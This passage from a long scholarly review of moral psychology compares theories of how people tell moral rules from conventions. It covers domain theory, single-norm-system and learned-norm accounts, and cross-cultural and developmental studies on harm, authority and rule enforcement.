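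Even a weak bias of this kind can matter. Suppose each child copies a rule from one adult, and in every generation one in a hundred children who would have copied a rule permitting beatings adopts a rule forbidding them instead, while nobody makes the opposite change. If everyone started with the old rule, only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, would still have it after a hundred generations. In Millikan's sense, the new rule would be less conventional than a dress code, because something besides precedent helped it spread, even though nearly everyone who holds it learned it from someone else. Leibo and colleagues' 2024 paper allows for such rules.

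The main gap in the model is that it does not explain how a rule gets into the database. Punishment cannot be the only signal, because children acquire some rules before they see anyone punished for breaking them. The psychologist Carolyn Pope Edwards studied records of children's misbehaviour in a Luo-speaking community in Kenya and a toddler classroom in Poughkeepsie, New York, and found that the children often received explicit instructions, commands and threats. But adults also explain dress codes, so if instruction were enough, children should treat the pajama rule as they treat the rule against hitting, and in Turiel's interviews they do not.

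### One store of rules or two

In *Two Theories About the Cognitive Architecture Underlying Morality* (2008), Daniel Kelly and Stich compare this model with domain theory. Domain theorists had not described the mental mechanisms behind children's answers in much detail, so Kelly and Stich built a model of domain theory for the comparison. In it, the mind keeps two separate stores of rules. The moral store holds only rules about harm, justice and rights, along with the information that these rules apply everywhere and do not depend on authority. All other rules go into the conventional store, with the information that they do not apply everywhere and do depend on authority.

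If this is right, children's criterion judgments should fall into two fixed sets, a moral set for rules about harm, justice and rights and a conventional set for all other rules.

If all norms are in a single database, people's answers about authority, scope and seriousness need not go together. People want to follow any norm in the database whether or not an authority supports it, so we would expect them to say that an authority cannot make a breach acceptable. But the norm may apply only to unmarried men or to members of one caste, and a breach may be trivial. Some rules against harm may also be outside the database, among the rules people follow out of prudence or fear. Kelly and Stich therefore expect answers in "just about any combination." The Orthodox Jewish children thought that certain religious rules did not depend on authority but bound only Jews, which is a combination that the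 two-store model rules out.

Kelly and Stich also describe an online study they ran with three colleagues on harmful acts less familiar to children than hitting. In one story, a third-grade teacher spanks a disruptive boy who keeps hitting other children. When the law and the principal forbade spanking, 8% of participants said it was OK, compared with 48% when both allowed it. In another story, a ship's officer gives a sailor five lashes for being drunk on duty. Only 6% thought this was OK on a modern American ship, but 52% thought it was OK if it happened three hundred years ago, when whipping was common and almost everyone approved of it.

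These results count against the claim that people always judge harmful acts without regard to authority or period. They do not show that most people's judgments of spanking depended on authority, since 52% still rejected it when the law and the principal allowed it. In the first version, the teacher also broke the law and disobeyed her principal, so some participants may have objected to that as well as to the spanking. Domain theorists could add that punishing a boy for hitting others is a mixed case, unlike an unprovoked blow.

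Kelly and Stich conclude that the evidence favours the single database, but it does so only weakly, because that model allows almost any result. If nearly everyone had rejected spanking whatever the law, Kelly and Stich could have said that the rule against it was in the database. The model's supporters also need to explain why rules against hitting enter the database more readily than rules about dress, since so many studies with children found the moral set of answers for hitting and the conventional set for dress. The philosopher Shaun Nichols proposes that people learn all these rules from others but treat some differently because breaking them arouses strong feelings.

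Kelly and Stich do not deny that people ordinarily distinguish moral rules from conventional ones, but they suspect that the two categories overlap. In their example, someone who wears a clown suit to his father's funeral both breaks a convention and does something morally wrong.

### Rules that people follow only if others do

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society* (2006), distinguishes social from moral norms by people's reasons for following them. In her account, a person prefers to follow a social norm only if enough other people follow it and enough of them think she should do so. She follows a moral norm whatever she expects of others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts approaches like Bicchieri's, which use everyday notions such as belief and preference, with theories that posit a dedicated norm system.

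Suppose a girl in a line for movie tickets would wait her turn only if she thought that at least 70% of the others would wait and at least half expected her to. If she believes that 90% wait and 80% expect her to, she prefers to wait. If she believes that only 40% wait, she would rather push in, even if everyone expects her to wait. Waiting in line is a social norm for her because her preference depends on these beliefs. It would be a moral norm if she would wait even when everyone else was pushing in.

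Driving on the right is different again, because a driver who expects others to keep right already has a reason to keep right too. The girl in line would reach the ticket window sooner by pushing in, so what others expect of her matters more than it does for the driver.

This test supports Turiel's view that people treat some rules differently from others, but it does not determine which rules those are. One pupil may refuse to hit anyone even when the whole class is fighting, while another refrains only because his classmates do. Someone may also refuse to eat a forbidden food whatever others do, even though she knows it is harmless. Conventionalists can accept all this and could add that the difference is one of degree. A person might keep a promise even if only 5% of other people kept theirs, but not if nobody did.

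Bicchieri's test also measures something different from Turiel's. A boy may steal because everyone around him steals and he is tired of losing out, yet still think it wrong. His preference for honesty depends on others being honest, so by Bicchieri's test honesty is a social norm for him, while Turiel would score his judgment as moral. Bicchieri's classification therefore cannot simply replace Turiel's.

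Its main difficulty is finding out what people's preferences depend on. Someone who has always lived among honest people has never had to decide whether to stay honest among thieves, and may guess wrongly about what she would do. Observing behaviour does not settle the question either, because players who cooperate in a single anonymous game may be following a norm unconditionally, or may cooperate only because they expect the others to.

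### The reasons behind a judgment

Another philosopher, Nicholas Southwood, proposes in a 2011 article in the journal *Mind* that moral and conventional judgments differ in their grounds, meaning the reasons people have for them. He rejects the ideas that they differ in subject matter or in logical form, for example because moral judgments apply to everyone. W. A. Edmundson, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, an online law journal, explains that on Southwood's view a judgment is conventional if the person's reasons must refer at least partly to a social practice. A moral judgment can rest on a practice only indirectly.

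A pupil who thinks hitting is wrong only because the school forbids it is making a conventional judgment about a harmful act, but his judgment can be moral if he thinks hitting is wrong because it hurts. Likewise, a pupil's decision not to wear pajamas to class can rest on a moral judgment if his reason is a classmate's intense fear of them rather than a dress code.

The exception for indirect reference to a practice matters because many moral judgments take conventions into account. Driving on the left is wrong in a country where everyone keeps right, because it could kill someone. The convention determines which side is dangerous, but the reason not to endanger people does not depend on it.

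Southwood's proposal fits the part of Turiel's method that sorts the reasons children give. "It hurt him" and "the school has a rule" are different grounds, whatever the child says about authority. According to Jotwell, Southwood also does not rule out the conventionalist view that all moral judgments are really conventional judgments that people mistakenly project beyond their own social practices. He disagrees more clearly with Leibo and colleagues about norms themselves, since he thinks that certain attitudes people hold make up conventional norms but are no part of moral norms.

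Edmundson raises a difficulty using the custom, at some Oxbridge-style dinners, of passing the port in one direction. A don might defend the custom solely by appeal to some general value it serves. His judgment still seems conventional, though his reason does not refer to the practice. Southwood replies that such a defence leaves out that the practice is *ours* and that we are attached to it. But if so, the don's own account of his reasons does not settle what kind of judgment he has made.

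People may also have no reasons to offer for a judgment. Sripada and Stich describe an interview study in which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt told participants about a brother and sister who have sex once, in secret and with two forms of contraception, and are glad they did. Participants said at once that it was wrong, and many stuck to this even when they could not explain why. They cited neither a custom nor anything else that made the act wrong. Their judgments are hard to classify under Southwood's proposal, because he does not say what is sufficient to make a judgment moral.

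### A norm system that children learn

Sripada and Stich infer that the norm system is innate, partly from the fact that every known society, including isolated ones, has norms and that children acquire them early and reliably. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes disagrees, arguing in *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (2024) that children learn from their culture how to think about norms, as well as which norms to follow.

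Heyes thinks that children inherit general ways of learning, such as associating an action with its consequences, which humans share with other animals and use for many purposes. A child who has been scolded several times for touching a vase may stop touching it without understanding that there is a rule. She needs more specialised abilities to state the rule, discuss whether it is fair or tell someone else to obey it. Heyes thinks children build these abilities out of reasoning and an understanding of other minds, with help from the people around them. A learned ability can still be quick and automatic, as word recognition is for skilled readers, and nobody supposes that humans evolved a separate mechanism for reading.

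Her account suits conventionalists better than Sripada and Stich's does, because even the specialised ability to treat a rule as binding would come from other people. It also fits Leibo and colleagues' idea that people decide what is appropriate by completing learned patterns, much as a language model produces the likely next word. That process does not require an innate norm system. But like Turiel's account, hers holds that children actively build their understanding from social experience. It is also compatible with an unlearned dislike of seeing others in pain, so it leaves open whether harm has a special role.

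Heyes most needs to explain why normative thinking is universal. Many societies have had no writing, but anthropologists know of none without norms. One answer is that people invented normative thinking very early and every later society inherited it. This is hard to test because it would be unethical to raise children without norms to see whether they develop it anyway.

### What the views predict

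The table compares the predictions for a girl who grew up with ordinary rules against hitting and against wearing pajamas to class. In the first two cases, she visits a school that has no rule against the act and where nobody objects to it. In the third, a pupil uses a new toy that stings a classmate, and the girl has never seen anyone react to such a thing. In the last, the people in charge allow her to break a harmless custom that she has followed all her life, although others still follow it.

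Domain theorists expect her to condemn the new toy because she can see that it hurts. A conventionalist would expect the same if the sting reminds her of other acts that people disapprove of. Sripada and Stich's model could also give this result, because they suggest that people may store norms as typical examples and judge new acts by how similar they are. The third case would distinguish the theories only if the act were quite unlike anything she had seen people condemn, but most ways of hurting someone resemble others.

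The conventionalist prediction about the harmless custom relies on consolidation, the process by which an often repeated rule becomes an automatic habit of judgment. An asterisk marks a prediction inferred from a view rather than one its proponents make about such cases.

| View | Hitting, no rule | Pajamas, no rule | Unfamiliar act that hurts | Ingrained but harmless custom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
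| **Domain theory** | Wrong | Acceptable | Wrong, because it hurts | Acceptable to break |
| **Theory of appropriateness** | Appropriate there, but still seems wrong to her* | Appropriate there, though it may feel odd* | Wrong if it resembles acts people condemn* | Still seems wrong to break* |
| **Single norm system (Sripada and Stich)** | Wrong if the rule is in her database | Acceptable if the rule is outside it* | Wrong if a stored norm covers it* | Wrong to break if the rule is in her database |
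| **Conditional preferences (Bicchieri)** | She refrains if the norm is moral for her* | She may wear them* | Depends on whether she has a norm that covers it* | She keeps it while others do and expect her to* |
| **Grounds of judgment (Southwood)** | Wrong if her reason is the pain* | No practice there to make it wrong* | Wrong if her reason is the pain* | Wrong to break while her group keeps it* |
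| **Learned norm system (Heyes)** | Wrong if she has learned to apply the rule everywhere* | Acceptable if she has learned that dress rules are local* | Depends on what she has learned about similar acts* | Wrong to break if she has learned to treat it as binding* |

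## Do the signs of a moral judgment go together across cultures and cases?

Children who think that no teacher could make hitting right usually also think it would be wrong in another country, and say it is wrong because it hurts someone. If domain theory is right, these signs of a moral judgment (authority independence, generality, and an appeal to harm, injustice or rights) should occur together for moral rules and be absent together for conventions. Critics have found quite a few acts that produce some of the signs without the others, but it is less clear how much these cases help conventionalists.

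### Why the signs should go together

Turiel took his interview questions from philosophers who never agreed on what makes a judgment moral, so he needs some other reason to think the answers identify moral judgments. Stich (2019), in *The Quest for the Boundaries of Morality*, offers one possibility, that "moral judgment" names a natural kind, as "gold" does. People once picked out gold by eye and sometimes mistook fool's gold for it. Scientists then looked for properties that most samples of gold shared and other things lacked, and defined gold by those properties. If the three signs regularly accompany judgments that seem plainly moral, and are missing from judgments that seem plainly conventional, psychologists could define moral judgments the same way.

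Stich himself thinks the evidence is against this idea. The philosopher Victor Kumar replies that a cluster of this kind can have exceptions. An exception might be a harmless act that people consider wrong everywhere, whatever the authorities decide, or a harmful act that they accept once somebody permits it.

### Harmless acts that people condemn anyway

Shweder, Mahapatra and Miller raised the problem in 1987. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they interviewed orthodox Hindus living around a medieval temple in Bhubaneswar, India, and Christians and Jews from a middle-class neighbourhood near the University of Chicago. They asked about practices ranging from forms of address and sleeping arrangements to begging, wife beating and funeral rites. Both groups thought it was morally wrong for a man to kick a sleeping dog. Only the Hindus condemned a widow who ate fish two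 or three times a week, and judging by their answers, they considered this a moral wrong too. The Hindus seemed to regard hardly any rules as conventions.

Turiel, Killen and Helwig answered that the two groups disagreed about the facts, as they had also said of the case of the son who eats chicken after his father's death. The Hindus believed that fish was a "hot" food that would arouse the widow sexually, and that if she then had sex, she would offend her dead husband's spirit and cause great suffering. If that is why they objected, people in Bhubaneswar who doubt that fish has this effect should object less to widows eating it.

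Jonathan Haidt tried to address this reply by asking participants directly whether anyone got hurt. In 1993, he, Koller and Dias reported on interviews with richer and poorer people in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities, the relatively wealthy and westernised Porto Alegre and the poorer Recife. In one story, a family eats its dog after a car has killed it. In another, a man has sex with a dead chicken before cooking and eating it. Haidt also asked whether the person should be stopped or punished. To test whether participants applied their judgments to other countries, he described one where people often did the act and another where they never did, and asked whether both customs were OK.

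People in Recife treated such acts as moral offences more often than people in Philadelphia, with Porto Alegre in between. Social class made a bigger difference than location, and poorer participants in all three cities were more likely to treat the acts as moral offences. For the Brazilians and the poorer Americans, the researchers concluded, "Harm is neither necessary nor sufficient as a marker of moral issues."

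Berniūnas (2014), in *Delineating the Moral Domain in Moral Psychology*, points out that Haidt did not ask about authority. Stich cites Haidt's study as evidence that people can judge an act authority-independent while thinking it harmless, but the study can't show this without a question about authority. The question about punishment is no substitute, because people think breaking a convention is punishable too.

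Other researchers did ask about authority. Stich describes a 1987 study by Nisan that included children in traditional Arab villages in Israel. These children thought that mixed-sex bathing and calling a teacher by his first name would be wrong even in other places and even if the authorities allowed them. Domain theorists treat forms of address as a standard example of a convention.

Berniūnas and his colleagues later filled the gap in Haidt's method by asking participants about authority as well as harm. Their studies from 2016 and 2020, which the encyclopedia describes, used stories about acts such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag or defecating in a Buddhist temple. They asked whether anyone was harmed and, following Turiel closely, whether the act's wrongness depended on authority or place. Participants gave the moral pattern of answers about many acts that they called harmless,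 which is better evidence against domain theory than Haidt's.

Kurt Gray and his colleagues would still not accept that the acts seemed harmless to the participants. They think people understand every immoral act through a mental template of a deliberate agent and a suffering victim, and so perceive victims even where there are none. That may be right, but if a participant's denial of harm does not count against the theory, researchers need another way to measure whether she perceives harm.

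Haidt's interviews about the brother and sister who sleep together raise the same difficulty. Participants held on to their verdict after they had run out of reasons for it, which psychologists call moral dumbfounding. If they really had no reason, they condemned the act without appealing to harm. But the story stipulates that the obvious harms don't occur, and participants may not have believed this, since even two forms of contraception can fail. It is therefore hard to tell whether they had no reason or had one that the story ruled out.

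The answers about incest that Turiel and his colleagues collected in 1991 avoid this problem because they did not depend on such a story. Many of the high school and college students who condemned incest said it would be wrong in other countries and regardless of the law. To explain why, they typically appealed to custom, or to what was psychologically normal or in keeping with the biological or religious order, rather than to harm, justice or rights.

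### Disgust and hypothetical worlds

Shaun Nichols proposed that people treat a rule as more than a convention when breaking it arouses strong feelings, which could explain why the exceptions so often involve food, sex and bodies. He tested this by asking people about a dinner guest who spits in his glass of water before drinking it. American children judged this wrong everywhere, even if the host allowed it. College students also thought the host's permission made no difference, but they did not think the act would be wrong everywhere.

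Royzman, Leeman and Baron repeated the experiment in 2009 and asked whether the spitting had a bad effect on anyone. Of the participants, 71% thought it affected the other guests, and those who did were more likely to reject it even if the host allowed it. In a second experiment, they measured how easily participants were disgusted, then told them the story two weeks later. Participants' ratings of the harm predicted whether they thought the act would be wrong without a norm against it or in another country, but their sensitivity to disgust did not.

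This answers Nichols well, but it broadens the idea of harm. Spitting upsets the other guests because they have learned to find it revolting, and a strict enough dress code could make pajamas upsetting too. Royzman, Landy and Goodwin (2014) therefore distinguish acts that are harmful in themselves from acts that do harm only because of existing norms. Torturing a puppy would hurt it even if the whole community approved, but pajamas at school would upset nobody in a community that approved of them.

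Telling these apart requires people to imagine a community with different norms, which some do more readily than others. The 2014 paper reports that people with lower scores on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to insist that wearing pajamas to work would be wrong even in a culture where everyone had agreed to allow it. The paper suggests that this could also explain why Haidt's poorer participants moralised more, but it did not compare richer and poorer people, so this remains speculation. The result is a reason to be cautious about every study of this type, because an answer about an imaginary society may reflect how well someone handles hypothetical questions as well as what they think about the act.

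### Harmful acts that people sometimes permit

Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007), in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, searched for earlier studies reporting harmful acts that fail to produce the moral pattern and found none. They suspected that nobody had looked for such acts. Researchers had asked only about schoolyard harms, such as pulling hair, even when interviewing psychopathic murderers in prison.

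The earlier examples of the spanked pupil and the whipped sailor come from their online survey, which 1,635 adults completed. About 84% of them lived in the United States. Each participant read two versions of one story and, after each, said whether the act was OK and rated how bad it was from 0 to 9. In six of the nine stories, the two versions differed in whether an authority prohibited the act.

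| Act | OK if prohibited | OK if not prohibited |
|---|---|---|
| Physically abusing commandos in a mock interrogation | 9% | 58% |
| Hitting at school | 14% | 52% |
| Spanking a disruptive pupil | 5% | 44% |
| Whipping a sailor | 6% | 22% |
| Abusing a prisoner | 1% | 15% |
| Pulling hair at school | 4% | 14% |

The figures combine answers from people who read the versions in either order, which is probably why the spanking figures are slightly lower than those Kelly and Stich reported later. The order affected the answers in all but three of the story sets, and the researchers were not sure how to interpret this.

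The other pairs varied time or place. In one, 11% of participants thought slavery was OK in ancient Greece and Rome, and 7% thought so for the American South. Kelly and colleagues call this difference dramatic, but about nine in ten participants condemned slavery in each setting. A story about funeral cannibalism tested Nichols's idea. The story presumably disgusted many participants, but 74% accepted the custom in foreign cultures, compared with 56% in Northern California. Strong feelings therefore did not make everyone generalise.

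In *Mistakes to Avoid in Attacking the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Rosas (2012) argues that most of these cases were badly chosen. The sailor, the pupil and the prisoner had all done something wrong, so the harm was a punishment. Someone can consistently think that the law should decide whether teachers may use corporal punishment and that no law could make it right to beat an innocent child.

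Rosas regards the remaining story, about hitting, as the toughest evidence in the study because the victim is innocent and the setting is a schoolyard. He argues that the teacher's permission makes this a case of mixed domains. Participants now have to consider both a moral rule against hitting and the teacher's authority over her school, and "OK" may mean only that the pupil has not broken the school's rules. He suspects something like this happened, since permission made hitting acceptable to 52% but hair-pulling, a very similar act, to only 14%. He suggests asking separately whether the act breaks the authority's rule and whether it breaks a moral one.

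Separate questions would be an improvement. But Turiel's interviews also ask about a teacher who allows hitting, so if permission creates a mixed case, they have the same defect. Rosas would have to explain why the ambiguity misled so many adults and so few four-year-olds. Still, the results for two minor assaults differed by 38 percentage points, so it is risky to conclude much from either one. In four of the six stories, most participants rejected the act even when no authority prohibited it.

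### Wrongs in distant places and times

Most of these participants were American internet users. In *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015) put similar questions to 237 adults in a wider range of places. They interviewed villagers in western Ukraine, city dwellers in California, and people in five small-scale societies, including Tsimane' and Shuar communities in South America that live by gardening, hunting and fishing.

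Their seven stories avoided harm that might seem deserved. In one, a man beats his wife without provocation, and in another, someone who started a fight bribes a witness so that the innocent party is punished. Interviewers read the stories aloud in the local language and checked that people understood them. Participants rated each act on a five-point scale from "extremely bad" to "extremely good". They then rated it again supposing that a local authority had said it was not bad, that it had happened long ago, and that it had happened far away in another society.

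Fessler and colleagues expected these changes to soften people's judgments. Their hypothesis, which they call moral parochialism, is that people benefit from condemning wrongdoers mainly among their neighbours, where it protects their reputation and deters attacks on them. People should therefore have evolved to be less troubled by distant wrongs and inclined to follow influential people nearby. In all seven societies, participants judged the acts less severely if they had happened long ago or far away. Approval by an authority clearly softened judgments in four societies, and the effect in the other three was in the same direction but statistically unreliable.

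In *When injustice is at stake, moral judgements are not parochial*, Piazza and Sousa (2016) reanalysed the same data. They took the cases in which a participant first judged an act bad or extremely bad, and counted how many of those participants' judgments were still bad or extremely bad after each change.

| Society | Adults | Authority approves | Long ago | Far away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsimane' (Bolivia) | 30 | 88% | 77% | 84% |
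| Shuar (Ecuador) | 32 | 94% | 92% | 92% |
| Yasawa (Fiji) | 49 | 87% | 86% | 83% |
| Karo Batak (Indonesia) | 34 | 96% | 91% | 91% |
| Sursurunga (Melanesia) | 30 | 96% | 97% | 98% |
| Storozhnitsa (Ukraine) | 30 | 98% | 89% | 88% |
| California | 32 | 86% | 90% | 89% |

The result for the Ukrainian villagers depends heavily on how softening is counted. Fessler and colleagues found some of the strongest softening there, including in response to authority. Yet only 2% of the villagers' responses changed from wrong to not wrong when an authority approved, the lowest figure of all. Many more moved from "extremely bad" to "bad", which Piazza and Sousa think has little psychological meaning. Even if such changes count, most responses in every society did not soften.

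In *Moral parochialism misunderstood*, Fessler, Holbrook and colleagues (2016) reply that they never predicted that distant wrongs would become acceptable, only that they would trouble people less. When they reanalysed the answers as simply wrong or not wrong, they still found the effect in six of the seven societies. On average, participants who softened their judgments outnumbered those who hardened them by more than four to one when an authority approved, more than nine to one for acts long ago and more than eleven to one for acts far away.

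Those ratios probably exaggerate the effect. Someone who starts at "extremely bad" cannot give a harsher answer later, so careless answering alone would produce more softening than hardening. But Holbrook, Yoon and colleagues (2022) found a similar result elsewhere, in *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm*. They questioned 52 people on the streets of Seoul and 69 in Los Angeles about six of the seven stories, without registering their analysis plan in advance. On a nine-point scale, where 1 meant extremely bad and 5 meant neither good nor bad, both groups' ratings averaged about 2.0 at first. After each of the three changes, the averages rose to between 2.2 and 2.4 in Los Angeles and between 2.4 and 2.6 in Seoul. Every shift was statistically reliable, and every average remained well on the bad side of the scale.

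For domain theory, it matters more that people still call the act wrong than that they call it slightly less wrong. Turiel's interviewers ask children whether hitting would be all right in another country, not whether it would be exactly as bad. By that standard, roughly nine responses in ten still showed generality and authority independence. Appeals to harm, the third sign, were less common. When Holbrook and colleagues asked people to justify their first ratings, most restated the offence ("because it is stealing") or repeated that it was bad, though these may just be brief answers to an obvious question.

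### Injustice in place of harm

Paulo Sousa, Jared Piazza and their colleagues think that Turiel's pattern is real but that harm alone doesn't produce it. On their view, people treat a harmful act as wrong everywhere, whatever the authorities decide, if and only if they think it is unjust or violates someone's basic rights. Berniūnas gives the example of a dentist, who does nothing wrong if he causes pain to repair a tooth but does wrong if he causes it to get the gold in the tooth. In *What makes people think an action is morally wrong?* (2019), a short article for a psychology blog, Piazza and Sousa are more cautious and describe injustice as perhaps the most important of several considerations.

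This would explain why the results of the two large studies look so different. Participants may have thought that rough treatment in commando training was good preparation for capture, or that the pupil deserved the spanking, and so saw no injustice once the authorities allowed it. Hardly anyone could think that the wife whose husband beats her without provocation benefits from the beating or deserves it.

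But the explanation could become circular. If a participant accepts an act once it is permitted, a defender of the explanation can always say that the participant no longer sees it as unjust. To avoid this, researchers have to measure perceived injustice separately, before and after the act is permitted. Piazza and Sousa complain that Fessler and colleagues did not do this, and suggest that someone who hears that an authority approves of a beating may suppose the authority knows something she doesn't. That could well be true, but it doesn't support either side without the measurement.

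The shift from harm to injustice would also weaken domain theory. Turiel's onlooker works out that hitting is wrong largely from the victim's pain, but a dentist's patient is in pain too. To tell the two cases apart, the onlooker needs some idea of what people owe one another, and part of that seems to depend on local practice. For example, pushing into a ticket line is unfair only where people line up. Piazza and Sousa think the underlying idea is universal because humans are disposed to think in terms of mutual agreements to respect one another's basic interests. A conventionalist would say that children learn it from the rules around them.

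### What would follow if the signs came apart

Most of these figures do not directly show whether the signs go together. Suppose 80 out of 100 people say that no authority could make an act right, and 80 say it would be wrong in another country. If the two answers are unrelated, we would expect 80% of 80, or 64 people, to give both. If the signs cluster perfectly, the same 80 people give both and the other 20 give neither. The separate percentages are the same in both cases. Kelly and colleagues cannot tell the cases apart, because no participant answered questions both about authority and about another place or time. Fessler and colleagues asked everyone about all three, so their data could show whether the answers go together, but the percentages above treat each question separately.

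In a better study, each person would answer questions about authority, place and time for the same act, give her reasons, and say whether she thinks the act harms anyone or is unjust. The cases would include harmless taboos and unprovoked attacks as well as schoolyard cases, and the questions would separate "allowed by the rules" from "morally all right", as Rosas recommends. Domain theory predicts that the answers will go together, and that perceived harm or injustice will account for most of the pattern. It would be strong evidence against the theory if people who saw no harm or injustice in an act gave the moral answers as often as those who did. Comparing believers with doubters in the same community, such as neighbours in Bhubaneswar who disagree about the effects of eating fish, would be especially useful because both groups grew up with much the same rules.

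Conventionalists would also want to know how serious each person thinks the act is. In a 2002 conference paper mentioned in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elizabeth Fitton and Ann Dowker reported that when conventional offences seemed as serious as moral ones, children did not distinguish the two in their answers about rules or in the reasons they gave. We would expect this if moral rules differed from conventions only in degree. Turiel, however, found that children could consider a breach of convention, such as a boy wearing a dress to school, more serious than stealing an eraser. A conference paper is weak evidence, and Fitton and Dowker's result needs to be replicated.

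Research on psychopathy, an independent source of evidence on whether moral and conventional judgments are distinct, has produced mixed results. In 1995, Blair reported that ten psychopathic offenders responded to moral and conventional offences in the same way, while ten other offenders distinguished them. If one capacity can fail while the other survives, the two are probably separate. But in 2012, Aharoni and colleagues tested 109 offenders with a modified task that concentrated on authority, and psychopathy scores did not predict how well the offenders did.

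Even if the signs of a moral judgment do not always go together, norms need not all be conventions. Haidt concluded that morality has several partly innate foundations, including loyalty and sanctity as well as harm and fairness. He rejects where Turiel draws the boundary of morality but does not deny that one exists. Fessler and colleagues attribute their results to evolved mechanisms that respond to costs and benefits. The exceptions also fit Sripada and Stich's theory that people have a single system for norms, which leaves open whether moral rules are special.

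The harmless taboos support the conventionalist claim that people can come to treat a rule as binding everywhere even though breaking it hurts nobody. But conventionalists also have to explain why a large majority of responses in all seven societies still condemned theft or wife-beating after a local authority had approved of it. If these people learned what is wrong from the approval and disapproval around them, it is not obvious why the authority's approval changed so few of their minds.

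## Can learning from sanctions explain why some acts seem wrong without any rule?

People refuse to accept hitting even when an authority allows it. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to consolidation, in which a rule becomes so automatic that people no longer connect it with anyone's approval. Domain theorists think people still condemn hitting because they can see that it hurts someone, whether or not it is allowed.

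By age four, children have usually seen hitting hurt people and draw disapproval many times, so their judgments about hitting cannot show which of these explanations is right. Unfamiliar harms and ingrained but harmless customs are better tests.

### Habit without harm

Conversational distance is one such custom, and Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) use it to illustrate implicit norms in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*. People agree on when someone is standing too close, but they have no standard wording for the rule and may not know why they follow or enforce it. If deep habit makes a norm seem unconditional, standing too close should seem wrong even where nobody minds. Domain theorists would instead expect people to say it is fine in a country where everyone stands closer.

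This is hard to test because someone who does not know that she follows a rule will be puzzled if an interviewer asks what would happen without it. Standing very close also makes people uncomfortable, so domain theorists can point to a harm, as they could with the spitting dinner guest. The interviewer would therefore have to describe a place where people stand close and like it. A participant might then say that standing close is fine there and still want to step back herself. Consolidation would explain her discomfort but not her judgment, which is what Turiel's questions are meant to measure.

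Language is a problem for the habit explanation. People learn their first language earlier than most other conventions and use it all day, yet English speakers do not think the French are wrong to call a dog *chien*. So a rule can be ingrained and still seem local. Something else must make the rule against hitting seem to apply everywhere, either the harm itself or further evidence children pick up from other people.

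### New harms, and creatures that like being hit

In 1985, Judith Smetana came close to testing how children judge a harm they have never been punished for. She told preschool children about acts with nonsense names and described the circumstances of each, such as whether it made another child cry or only broke a rule. The children used these descriptions to tell moral offences from conventional ones, though nobody could have scolded them for the invented acts. But a child whose parents had often told her off for making someone cry could give the same answers.

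Zelazo, Helwig and Lau (1996), in *Intention, Act, and Outcome in Behavioral Prediction and Moral Judgment*, separated acts from their usual effects in stories they told to 72 children aged three to five and 24 undergraduates. In the ordinary stories hitting hurt, and in the reversed ones it gave pleasure, so that an animal was happy when someone hit it. Most participants of every age judged whether an act was acceptable solely by its outcome. According to Nobes, Panagiotaki and Bartholomew (2016), in *The influence of intention, outcome and question-wording*, 80.7% of the children did so in the ordinary stories, and the figures for the reversed ones were similar.

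Helwig, Zelazo and Wilson (2001), in *Children's judgments of psychological harm in normal and noncanonical situations*, found much the same with hurt feelings. Their 92 participants were three-, five- and seven-year-olds and adults. In one story, a boy gets a puppy as a present and is frightened of it. Even three-year-olds took such unusual reactions into account.

These results count against the idea that children just learn a list of forbidden acts. Adults must have scolded most of these children for hitting and encouraged them to stroke animals gently. If consolidation had made "hitting is wrong" automatic, we would expect the children to resist the idea that hitting some creatures is all right. Whatever has become automatic must be more abstract, such as a rule against making others unhappy. A conventionalist can accept this, but then has to explain how children learn the abstract rule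 from how people respond to particular acts.

Nobes and colleagues object to the wording of the questions. After a story in which a girl hits an animal by accident, "Is it okay for her to hit the dax?" could sound like a question about the result, and even someone who thinks the girl is blameless might answer no. They told ordinary stories from both studies to 169 adults and children aged four to eight. The original question produced the original result. When they asked instead whether the girl was good, bad or just okay, intention and outcome influenced four- and five-year-olds about equally, and from five or six children relied mainly on intention. This result matters for Turiel, whose onlooker considers why the attacker hit. The objection is weaker against the finding about creatures that enjoy being hit, because the question named the act and the children could have rejected it.

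Harm does not always produce a moral judgment, however. Rhodes and Chalik (2013) told 124 children aged three to nine about people from different social groups. The children thought it wrong to harm a member of one's own group regardless of the rules, but wrong to harm a member of the other group only if an explicit rule forbade it. The victim suffers in both cases, so Turiel's onlooker should object to both. Children who had learned not to harm others by being corrected over playmates and siblings would have some reason to limit the rule to people of the same group.

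### Children who enforce pointless rules

Children can also treat a rule as binding when breaking it harms no one. In 2008, Hannes Rakoczy, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello taught two- and three-year-olds a simple game. A puppet then asked to join in and made a mistake. The children protested, criticised the puppet or tried to teach it more often than when it did the same thing in a context where this was not a mistake. The three-year-olds did so more explicitly. The children had only recently learned the rule, so they did not need harm or long habit to hold someone else to it.

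Children may not need to see any sanctions to infer a norm. *Young children use pedagogical cues to modulate the strength of normative inferences* (Butler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) reports that in some contexts children infer a norm from almost any confident, deliberate action on an unfamiliar object, even if nobody is demonstrating it for them. This is a problem for a theory that traces norms to patterns of approval and disapproval. Leibo and colleagues could reply that one confident action is a small precedent, and that children who have learned many rules expect more.

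Children do not seem to start enforcing rules sooner when breaking them causes harm. According to the review in *Preschoolers Understand the Moral Dimension of Factual Claims*, children begin to protest at breaches of game rules and at moral offences at about the same age, around three. However, the three-year-olds in a 2012 study by Marco Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello held outsiders to moral rules but not to game rules.

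The result fits Turiel's claim that children regard conventions as local. But children may excuse an outsider because they think he probably doesn't know the game's rules, not because they think the rules don't apply to him. They may still condemn him for harming someone because they assume everyone knows not to. The experimenters could test this by having the outsider learn the game before breaking its rules.

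### How a child could learn how far a rule reaches

The philosopher Shaun Nichols, who earlier attributed the moral pattern to strong feelings, has since developed the most detailed account of how children could learn it from other people. In *Rational Rules* (2021), he argues that children use general-purpose statistical reasoning to work out what a rule covers and whom it binds. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, explains that Nichols thinks children learn most rules by being told them, usually by their parents, rather than through reward and punishment.

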